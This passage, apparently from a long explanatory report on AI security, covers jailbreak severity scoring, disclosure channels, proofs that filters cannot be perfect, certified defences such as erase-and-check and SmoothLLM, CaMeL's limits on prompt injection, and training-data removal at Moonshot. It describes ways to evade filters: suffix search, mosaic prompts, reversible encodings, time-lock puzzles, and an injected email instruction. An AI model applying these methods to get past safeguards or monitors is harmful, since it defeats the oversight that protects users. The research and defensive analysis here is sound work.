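The scale divides the attacker's effort into discoverability and ease of weaponisation. Ease of weaponisation concerns skill with language models, whereas capability gain concerns skill in cybersecurity. A jailbreak can therefore help expert hackers a great deal and still be hard for them to use.

The more effort a jailbreak takes, the lower its severity rating, so two jailbreaks that obtain the same output can get different ratings. The public jailbreak that broke DeepSeek-V4-Pro in 15 minutes would get the top score for discoverability. AISI's automated attack on Anthropic's classifiers is harder to rate, even if we ignore that it dealt with biology. The institute spent months inventing the attack and withheld some details, which suggests a low score for discoverability. Its score for ease of weaponisation is unclear because running it took 660,000 queries but little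 human work, and the draft defines ease of weaponisation by human effort but also treats many retries as a reason for a low score.

A jailbreak that a researcher has reported in confidence may score zero for discoverability, then get the maximum score the day somebody posts it online. This is reasonable as a measure of immediate danger, but it also gives researchers an incentive to publish, because keeping a jailbreak secret can make it look less urgent to the company that has to fix it.

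### Who should do the rating

Resilient Cyber compares the proposal with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which security teams have used for nearly two decades to rate software flaws from 0 to 10. If AI companies own the scale used to rate their own models, they will face the same doubts as software vendors who score their own flaws. The article recommends moving the work to an independent body such as OWASP, a security organisation that is already developing a scoring system for AI vulnerabilities. Its author is a founding member of that OWASP project, so he has a stake in the recommendation.

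His other criticism is that the score's four axes don't take account of what the model is connected to. A jailbreak of a customer-service chatbot is a much smaller problem than the same jailbreak of an agent that controls a company's servers. CVSS has a similar gap because it measures how bad a flaw could be in theory, and organisations that used it alone to decide what to repair often chose badly. The US government's cybersecurity agency has now replaced it as the basis for federal repair deadlines.

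Another scale, 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation*, rates jailbreaks from 0 to 10 by how many models and vendors they affect, how flexibly they work across subjects and how dangerous the outputs are. It does not consider the attacker's effort, so a hard attack and an easy one with equal results would score the same.

The Frontier Model Forum's proposal in November was the next step towards a common scale. Ferreira says it is modelled on CVSS and grades capability gains, scope and ease of deployment, which are close to three of Anthropic's axes. The Forum represents more than one company, but Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind are all members, so giving it ownership of the scale doesn't fully answer the objection about self-rating.

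### Reporting a jailbreak safely

A shared scale is useful only if jailbreaks are reported to the people who can fix them. The government's letter in June gave no details, so Anthropic had to infer which report had prompted the order. Gleave and his co-author Rich Barton-Cooper wrote in August that most developers offer no suitable way to report a jailbreak, which is a problem for researchers without Amazon's access to the White House.

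Only OpenAI and Anthropic had concrete routes for reporting jailbreaks at the time. For jailbreaks related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, both ran bounty programmes that required researchers to be accepted and sign a non-disclosure agreement. Anthropic's agreement covered even jailbreaks it had already fixed. It was unclear whether participants could warn another company whose model had the same weakness. People who tested models outside the programmes took a legal risk, because asking a model for harmful material breaks the companies' rules of use.

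Google, Meta and SpaceXAI excluded jailbreaks from their programmes for reporting security flaws. Google argued that jailbreaks need long-term work across several disciplines and pointed people to the feedback buttons in its products. Gleave and Barton-Cooper disagree because some methods let a developer block a whole class of jailbreaks from a few examples. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper emailed SpaceXAI, then called xAI, about a universal jailbreak that had produced instructions for a chemical weapon. He received only an automated reply.

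The companies have a reason for secrecy, because publishing a jailbreak before it is fixed gives it to criminals. Gleave and Barton-Cooper accept this but think temporary secrecy would be enough. Software researchers have long kept flaws private for a few months while the vendor repairs them, and then published. Nasr and colleagues likewise waited 90 days before describing their extraction attack on ChatGPT.

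Anthropic's new channel for cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 comes much closer to that practice. Anyone can submit a jailbreak without signing a non-disclosure agreement, tell other affected companies, and publish once they have agreed the timing with Anthropic. But Anthropic pays nothing for submissions, and the stricter terms still applied to weapons jailbreaks when Gleave and Barton-Cooper wrote. They suspect that Anthropic opened a channel for cyber but not for weapons more because of pressure from the June order than because of any difference in danger.

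In the longer term, they want an independent clearinghouse to receive reports, rate them against a common standard and tell every affected company at once. The CERT Coordination Center has done similar work for ordinary software since 1988. In July, researchers from several American universities released FLARE-AI, a tool that sends reports about AI systems to that centre, but it depends on companies being willing to respond. The clearinghouse would also have to decide whom to trust with a working jailbreak. Anthropic has promised to notify the government quickly about significant jailbreaks, but Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, warned that the June order could make developers less open with officials.

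### The November pause

On 30 November, Amodei (2026) announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, describes the aim as making safety and security measures keep pace with development. Unlike the earlier withdrawal, which the government ordered, this pause was voluntary and came before the models reached the public.

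The announcement also included a delay of at least six weeks in training the next model. This separate measure is mainly intended to protect the model's weights from theft and improve its alignment, according to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026). Amodei still considers a halt to AI development neither feasible nor desirable. He wants Congress to require risk assessments, testing and audits, which would come closer to the legal process that Anthropic had said was missing in June.

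The severity scale rates jailbreaks that somebody has already found. A decision to release a model also depends on how hard the next one will be to find, so Anthropic can't use the scale alone to decide when its filters are good enough to end the pause.

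## Whether all attacks can be listed, searched or ruled out

Anthropic has to decide when its filters are good enough without knowing which jailbreaks nobody has found yet. It is impossible to remove this uncertainty by testing every possible input. The other way to remove it is to prove that no input can cause a certain failure. Such proofs exist for a few narrow properties, while other proofs show that some kinds of perfect filter cannot exist. Even if a model is easy to fool, a developer can still limit how much harm a successful attack does.

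### Trying every input

Suppose an attacker may add 20 tokens to a request, as in the suffix attacks of 2023. If the model's vocabulary has 100,000 tokens, the number of possible additions is

$$100{,}000^{20} = (10^5)^{20} = 10^{100}.$$

A trillion computers that had each tested a trillion strings a second since the Big Bang would have tested about $4\times10^{41}$ strings by now. Twenty tokens is only about 15 words, but Kimi K3.1 Pro accepts a million tokens, according to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*. With the same vocabulary, there are about $10^{5{,}000{,}000}$ possible inputs of that length.

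Nobody can list all $10^{100}$ possible suffixes of 20 tokens, but their number alone doesn't show that successful attacks are common. If one in a million works, there are $10^{94}$ successful suffixes, but there could also be only one.

The size of the search space doesn't protect a model either. If one string in a million works, an attacker who tries strings at random needs a million tries on average to find one, however many strings there are. A guided search can do much better, because it builds on the changes that helped. The original suffix search needed about 256,000 queries to optimise 20 tokens, a tiny fraction of the $10^{100}$ possibilities.

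Random testing can put an upper limit on the share of inputs that work, as it did for FAR.AI's 100 million combinations, but the resulting limit on their number may be too high to be useful. If there were $10^{100}$ possible suffixes and one in $10^{50}$ worked, there would be $10^{50}$ working suffixes, yet random testing would almost certainly never find one. Estimates of unseen memorised text have the same weakness with very rare strings.

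A claim about a huge number of cases can still be proved. For example, we can prove that the sum of two even numbers is always even without having to check every pair. Whether a similar proof is possible for a language model depends on what we want to prove.

### Behaviour that training makes rare but doesn't remove

Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, proved that under certain assumptions a prompt can always bring out behaviour that training has only made rare. Take rudeness as the example. They score every sentence from −1 (very rude) to +1 (very polite) and describe the model's distribution over texts, $P$, as a mixture of two sources:

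$$P=\alpha P_-+(1-\alpha)P_+.$$

$P_-$ is an ill-behaved source, $P_+$ is a well-behaved one, and $\alpha$ is the weight of the ill-behaved source before any prompt. This mixture is plausible because the training data came from both rude and polite writers. Safety training makes $\alpha$ small.

A prompt changes the weights. By Bayes' rule, the odds of the ill-behaved source after a prompt $s$ are

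$$\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}\cdot\frac{P_-(s)}{P_+(s)}.$$

If the ill-behaved source is much more likely than the other to produce $s$, the odds rise and so does the chance of a rude reply. The main assumption is that the two sources stay easy to tell apart, meaning that each further sentence drawn from $P_-$ raises the logarithm of the ratio by more than $\beta$ on average. The odds then grow roughly by a factor of $e^\beta$ per sentence, and enough sentences outweigh any $\alpha$ above zero.

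If $\gamma$ is the highest average score that the ill-behaved source can have after any prompt, some prompt brings the whole model's average below $\gamma+\epsilon$. Wolf and colleagues prove that this takes no more than about

$$\frac{1}{\beta}\left(\log\frac{1}{\alpha}+\log\frac{1}{\epsilon}+\log 4\right)$$

sentences. With an $\alpha$ of one in a million, a $\beta$ of 2 and an $\epsilon$ of 0.1, this comes to about nine. If further training makes the ill-behaved source another million times rarer, it rises only to about 16.

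Other precautions also lengthen the prompt an attack needs, but they don't make the attack impossible. A system prompt that encourages good behaviour adds length in proportion to its own. Choosing the best of $n$ replies adds $\log n/\beta$ sentences, or about two if $n$ is 100 and $\beta$ is 2. In a conversation, the attacker also has to write more to offset the model's own polite replies.

Wolf and colleagues tested the theory on Llama 2 13B, using a separately trained copy in place of the ill-behaved source because nobody can extract the real one. The chat model's behaviour changed after a few sentences, close to the three they predicted from their fitted values. They also estimated $\beta$ to be about five times as high for the chat model as for the base model. From this they conjecture that safety training may make bad behaviour rarer but easier to bring out with a prompt.

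The paper's summary applies the result to any behaviour with a non-zero probability, but the proof also requires that a part of the model with a fixed weight stays ill-behaved sentence after sentence. A model that makes one sentence in 1,000 rude at random, whatever text comes before, has no such part. The theorem therefore doesn't cover it, and no prompt can make it ruder. Real models do respond to context, and the harmful openings that Qi and colleagues gave to replies had roughly the effect that the theory predicts. But nobody has shown that a well-trained commercial model contains the lasting ill-behaved part that the proof requires.

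The result also covers only the model and its prompt. A classifier may block the prompt or the reply, and a company can limit the length of the input. The score applies to one sentence at a time, and a rude sentence is much easier to get than a long set of correct technical instructions. However, the formula gives a sufficient prompt length, so shorter prompts may also work.

### Filters that would have to be right about everything

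Training may leave unwanted behavior that an attack can still bring out, so a developer can add a filter that checks the model's input or output. Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023) give three arguments in *LLM Censorship* that no such filter can be perfect.

The first argument is about computer programs, which language models can read and write. Rice's theorem, from 1953, states that no method can decide for every program whether its behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have the property or none do. For example, suppose a filter could always determine whether a program will ever ring a bell. If we add a last line that rings a bell to a silent program, the new program rings it only if the original finishes. The filter could therefore determine whether any given program finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no method can do this for every program.

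Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem doesn't strictly apply to real systems, which have limited memory and limited inputs. They still consider it relevant because checking what a program does is also hard in practice, as decades of work on detecting malicious software have shown. But the theorem rules out only a filter that classifies every program correctly. A filter can still correctly classify nearly all the programs people ask for and block the ones it can't assess, which would inconvenience some programmers without letting a harmful program through.

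The next argument does work for texts of limited length. Suppose the pupil can have the homework tutor rewrite its replies using a reversible rule. If the filter has to block an essay on volcanoes, it should also block a disguised version that the pupil can turn back into the essay. But some reversible rule turns the essay into a permitted reply, such as a list of spelling words. The filter can't detect which rules the pupil knows, so to be safe it must block the list too. The same is true of every other reply, so if the filter has to block one reply, it must block them all.

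This proof assumes that the model can apply any such rule without mistakes. Glukhov and colleagues noted that models in 2023 often couldn't, and expected tools such as code interpreters to help. Today's models follow complicated instructions much better, so the assumption is now closer to the truth.

A bigger weakness of the proof is that it requires the filter to guard against every conceivable rule. A rule designed to turn one particular spelling list into an essay would have to contain the essay, so a pupil who had the rule wouldn't need the tutor. Real attackers need a rule they can choose before they know the answer. The proof also applies only to filters that check the reply but not the question. Anthropic's exchange classifier checks both, so it may detect a user and the model agreeing on a rule.

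Their last argument, which they call *mosaic prompts*, applies even to filters that see both. The pupil could ask for a paragraph about lava in one conversation and one about ash in another, and put them together at home. Each paragraph is ordinary homework help, and a filter that examines one conversation at a time never sees the essay. In general, a forbidden text is a structure $S$ filled with permitted pieces,

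$$w=S(e_1,e_2,\ldots,e_n),$$

and the filter sees each $e_i$ but neither $S$ nor the other pieces.

The user has to supply $S$, which can take most of the effort. A pupil could get a model to produce an essay one permitted letter at a time, but only by already knowing what the essay says. Glukhov and colleagues accept that the danger varies from case to case. It is probably greatest when users have the expertise to divide up a task and want to save time, and smaller with the novices that Anthropic designed its classifiers to stop. Monitoring across conversations can help, although the pieces may look innocent even to someone who sees them all.

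Glukhov and colleagues conclude that developers should treat the problem as one of computer security and add measures such as access control and user monitoring.

### Filters that are weaker than the model

Companies want filters to be much cheaper to run than the models they guard. Wei and colleagues argued in 2023 that this leaves a gap in protection, because a weak filter can't understand everything a strong model can. Ball, Gluch and colleagues used tools from cryptography to prove a version of that argument in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025).

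Their proof relies on *time-lock puzzles*. Anyone can quickly lock a message in such a puzzle, but opening it takes a long series of steps, and using more computers doesn't make this faster. Cryptographers believe that such puzzles exist but have not proved it. If a puzzle takes a minute to open, a model that can run for a minute on a prompt can read the message inside, but a filter that has to decide within a second can't.

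Ball and colleagues prove that, for any sufficiently varied source of harmless prompts, there is an attacker whose prompts make some model produce harmful output, and no filter that runs much faster than the model can tell those prompts from the harmless ones. The proof assumes that a message can be locked in a puzzle so that nothing about it can be learned before there has been time to solve the puzzle. A fast filter that could separate the two kinds of prompt would break this assumption by revealing something about the message sooner. A fast filter therefore has to let the attacker's prompts through or block harmless ones too.

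Ball and colleagues built the model specifically for their proof and call its behaviour contrived. The theorem shows that some models can't be protected in this way, but it doesn't show that Claude or GPT-6 is among them. They point out that in cryptography, weaknesses that looked artificial have often led to real attacks later. Their example is the theft of over $60 million from Ethereum smart contracts in 2016, which used a flaw that people had considered only theoretical. That is a good reason to take the theorem seriously, but it doesn't make the attack more likely to work on an existing chatbot.

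The theorem also covers only filters outside the model, so it doesn't apply to Anthropic's probe, which works inside Claude. Ball and colleagues conclude that safety requires access to the model's internals, and that intelligence can't be separated from judgment.

They also show that if the model shares a secret with the attacker, even a filter with much more computing time can't recognise the harmful prompts. This requires a model that cooperates with attackers. They find a similar barrier for filters that rewrite prompts instead of blocking them, and prove that a filter on the model's output can fail even if it runs for longer than the model does.

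That last result depends on what counts as harm. In the proof, checking whether an output is harmful takes longer than any practical filter can run. Ball and colleagues point out that if harm is easy to recognise, an output filter is easy to build. Their example of harm that is hard to recognise is a complicated business plan that cuts costs by subtly recommending the exclusion of certain clients. The theorem is more relevant to such a plan than to weapon instructions, which a specialist can recognise by reading them.

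### A guarantee for added text

None of these theorems rules out a filter with a guarantee, called a certificate, against a limited class of attacks. *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues, 2023) gives one for attacks that add text to a harmful request, using a method called *erase-and-check*.

Suppose a filter for the homework tutor recognises "write my essay" as forbidden, and a pupil gets past it by adding two meaningless words: "write my essay purple teapot". If each word is one token, erase-and-check with a limit of two examines three versions:

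| Tokens erased | Text the filter checks | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | write my essay purple teapot | Passes |
| 1 | write my essay purple | Passes |
| 2 | write my essay | Blocked |

One defence checks the full request and every version made by erasing tokens from the end, up to a set limit, and blocks the request if any version fails. If an attacker has added a suffix within that limit, one of the versions is the original request, whatever tokens the suffix contains. With a limit of 20 tokens, 21 checks cover all $10^{100}$ possible suffixes of that length and all the shorter ones.

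Let $F(P)$ be 1 if the filter blocks the request $P$ and 0 if it doesn't, and let $E(P+s)$ be the result of erase-and-check after an attacker has added a suffix $s$. Averaged over any set of harmful requests,

$$\mathbb{E}\,[E(P+s)]\;\ge\;\mathbb{E}\,[F(P)]\qquad\text{for every } s \text{ of at most } d \text{ tokens}.$$

The certified detection rate is therefore the filter's ordinary detection rate on undisguised requests, so Kumar and colleagues could measure it without running any attacks. It was 92% with Llama 2 as the filter, and 100% on 120 test requests with DistilBERT, a small language model they trained for the task. The guarantee doesn't cover the 8% of undisguised requests that Llama 2 missed.

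The number of checks depends on where the attacker may put the added text. If the text must be a single block but can go anywhere in the prompt, the method has to try erasing every possible block. If the added tokens can be scattered, it has to try erasing every possible set of tokens. For a prompt of 100 tokens, including the attacker's, the numbers of checks are as follows.

| Position of the added text | Up to 3 tokens | Up to 20 tokens |
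|---|---|---|
| At the end | 4 | 21 |
| One block, anywhere | 298 | 1,811 |
| Scattered | 166,751 | About $7\times10^{20}$ |

The numbers in the last row count the ways to choose up to $d$ of 100 tokens to erase, $\sum_{i=0}^{d}\binom{100}{i}$. In the paper's tests with DistilBERT, checking for scattered tokens took 0.32 seconds per prompt with a limit of two tokens, 4.59 seconds with a limit of four and 28.11 seconds with a limit of six. Checking for a single block was much faster, taking 0.3 seconds with a limit of 30.

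Each extra check also adds a chance of blocking a harmless request by mistake. If every check had an independent 0.1% chance of a false alarm, 21 checks would block 2% of harmless requests and 1,811 checks would block 84%. In practice, the problem is smaller because a filter tends to judge nearly identical texts the same way. With suffixes of up to 20 tokens, the Llama 2 version passed 97% of harmless prompts, but its accuracy fell faster when the added text could go anywhere. DistilBERT did better, probably because its training included harmless prompts with parts erased.

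Kumar and colleagues also tried checking only a random 30% of the shortened versions. This still caught over 90% of the suffixes from a gradient search and took less than 0.03 seconds per prompt. However, a defence that skips some versions has no guarantee.

The guarantee doesn't cover rephrased requests. If the pupil types "compose the piece my teacher set", erasing words can't turn it into "write my essay". The filter may still recognise the new wording, but this isn't guaranteed. Many jailbreaks rewrite the request, translate it or put it in a different format, and those that only add text often add far more than 20 tokens. The proof is valid for a kind of attack that was prominent in 2023, but it covers little of what attackers do now.

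### Certificates of 2025 and 2026

Later certificates are meant to cover changes to the text as well as additions. Several build on SmoothLLM, a defence that makes copies of a prompt, changes some characters at random in each and takes a majority vote of the model's responses. Changing a few characters should stop an optimised suffix from working but leave an ordinary request understandable.

*Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) sets out the certificate in full. If the attack fails on each altered copy with probability $r$, the chance that it fails on at least half of $N$ copies is

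$$\sum_{t=\lceil N/2\rceil}^{N}\binom{N}{t}r^t(1-r)^{N-t}.$$

With ten copies, the defence succeeds 99.4% of the time if $r$ is 0.8 and 83% of the time if $r$ is 0.6.

The certificate's calculation of $r$ assumes that the attack always fails once $k$ or more characters of the suffix have changed. *Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025) found that this rarely holds. In tests with two well-known attacks, the success rate fell exponentially as more characters changed, without dropping suddenly to zero. The paper therefore assumes only that an attack with $k$ or more changed characters fails with probability at least $1-\epsilon$. This assumption is more realistic, but it requires estimating $\epsilon$ from existing attacks. If a new attack survives changes better, as one written in plain language might, the calculated protection will be too high.

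Cheng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment*, randomly delete parts of the prompt and combine the results from many shortened copies. Their certificate covers every variant of a prompt that changes no more than a set number of tokens.

A simplified calculation shows why such a number is necessary. Suppose a prompt has 100 tokens, an attacker has changed $c$ of them and each copy keeps 20 at random. The chance that a copy contains none of the changed tokens is

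$$\binom{100-c}{20}\bigg/\binom{100}{20}.$$

If the attacker changes three tokens, about 51% of the copies contain none of them. If the attacker changes ten, under 10% do, so the attacker can influence nearly every copy. Each copy is also missing 80% of the prompt, which makes ordinary requests hard to understand. Cheng and colleagues therefore train the model to work with incomplete prompts.

On Llama 3, their defence cut the success rate of gradient-based attacks from 84.2% to 1.2%. It kept 94.1% of the model's usefulness on harmless requests, compared with 74.3% for defences that alter characters. The 1.2% was measured on one kind of attack and is not part of the guarantee. As with erase-and-check, the certificate counts changes to the text, but a request is harmful because of its meaning, which a paraphrase can keep while changing nearly every token.

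### Limiting what an injected instruction can do

A developer who can't guarantee that a model will recognise an attack can still restrict what the attack can do if the model misses it. CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, does this for agents that read untrusted text. It builds on Willison's 2023 proposal to use one model for planning and a separate one for reading that text.

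Suppose a librarian asks an assistant to find the bookbinder's latest email and send the delivery date to her colleague Priya. A *privileged* model sees only this request and writes a short program to fetch the email, extract the date and send it to Priya. A *quarantined* model, which has no tools, reads the email and returns a date. Ordinary software, called an interpreter, runs the program and is the only part that can use the tools.

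Suppose the email contains an instruction to forward the library's membership list to a stranger. Even if the quarantined model follows the instruction, it can return only a value for the date. The program has no step that forwards a list, and the privileged model never receives the email. At most, the attacker can make Priya expect the books on the wrong day.

Separating the models isn't enough if the plan itself depends on untrusted text. If the librarian says "send our price list to the address in the email", whoever wrote the email chooses the address. CaMeL therefore also labels every value. *CaMeLoT* (2026) explains that the labels record where a value came from and who may read it. Under the usual rule for such labels, a value $z$ computed from $x$ and $y$ gets

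$$\text{Sources}(z)=\text{Sources}(x)\cup\text{Sources}(y),\qquad \text{Readers}(z)=\text{Readers}(x)\cap\text{Readers}(y).$$

A summary of a public web page and a staff-only file is labelled staff-only. Before each use of a tool, the interpreter compares the labels with the developer's security policies. For example, it blocks an email that would send a staff-only price list to an outsider. This check doesn't depend on a language model noticing anything suspicious.

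*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that CaMeL stopped nearly all the injections in AgentDojo, the simulated workplace that Nasr and colleagues used for most of their injection tests, and completed a comparable share of ordinary tasks. According to *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), CaMeL was much more secure than Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching, two of the defences that Nasr and colleagues broke, and the loss of usefulness was comparatively modest. The paper predicts that this loss will shrink as models get better at planning and writing code.

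*The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) reports a much larger loss of usefulness. In its rerun of CaMeL, some injections succeeded with the policy checks off, while turning them on blocked every attack but made usefulness collapse. The two accounts don't necessarily conflict, because the result probably depends on how strict the policies are and how well the model writes the programs. Another design in the same comparison, Randori, was almost perfectly secure and as useful as an agent with no defence.

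Two injections also succeeded in CaMeL's original tests. In one, the user had told the agent to make a payment as a document instructed, which CaMeL's designers had said it wasn't meant to prevent. In the other, the agent quoted hotel reviews word for word, which the test's text-matching rule counted as a successful attack. Because four independent systems of this type had trouble with the same few cases, *The LLMbda Calculus* attributes the trouble to a limit of the whole approach rather than to a fault in any one design. If a user asks an agent to do whatever a document instructs, labels can't identify which of those instructions the user would regret.

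CaMeL also can't make the content of a permitted answer trustworthy. In the earlier cookbook review example, a quarantined model could still recommend the attacker's book, and the interpreter would deliver the summary as planned. CaMeL doesn't protect against jailbreaks either, because it treats the user's request as trusted.

### Removing dangerous knowledge from training

Against a malicious user, the nearest equivalent is a model that lacks the dangerous ability, so a successful jailbreak yields little of value. In Wolf and colleagues' terms, the aim is to make $\alpha$ zero, where their theorem no longer applies. This is particularly attractive for open-weight models, because anyone who downloads one can remove its other safeguards.

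*Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) describes how Moonshot tried to limit that model's hacking ability in October 2026. The model had become steadily better at finding and exploiting software flaws during its later training, although nobody had set out to teach it to hack. Moonshot traced the increase to security material in the general training data and security tasks in the reinforcement learning. It removed both and kept the general programming tasks.

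The company then measured the effect with its own test, which uses recently disclosed flaws in real software such as the Linux kernel. For each flaw, the model gets the source code, the finished program and a short hint, and has three attempts to take control of the program. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) gives the scores for four models.

| Model | Tasks solved |
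|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the predecessor | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the removal | 90.5% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% |

An internal version that Moonshot trained for comparison solved 90.5% of the tasks. The removal roughly doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%, but the released model still solved more than twice as many as Kimi K3. Much of the skill evidently comes from general programming ability, which Moonshot wanted to keep. Someone who understands how programs work can learn to break them without having read much about hacking.

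Removing dangerous knowledge should work better when it consists of specific facts that a model couldn't work out for itself. Even then, further training can restore the knowledge, as AISI found with protein models. A user may also be able to supply some of it in the prompt or let the model look it up.

Moonshot said it wanted to avoid advancing what freely available models can do in cyberattacks, a more modest aim than making the model harmless. It says K3.1 Pro remains behind closed models that had been public for at least three months. It also argues that open models help defenders, such as teams checking old code that rarely gets a security review. Maier takes this argument seriously but notes that Moonshot made the comparison with closed models using an internal test, which outsiders can't check.

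Maier still considers the experiment valuable because developers rarely publish results for the same model with and without such a removal. Maier suggests asking other companies to do the same.
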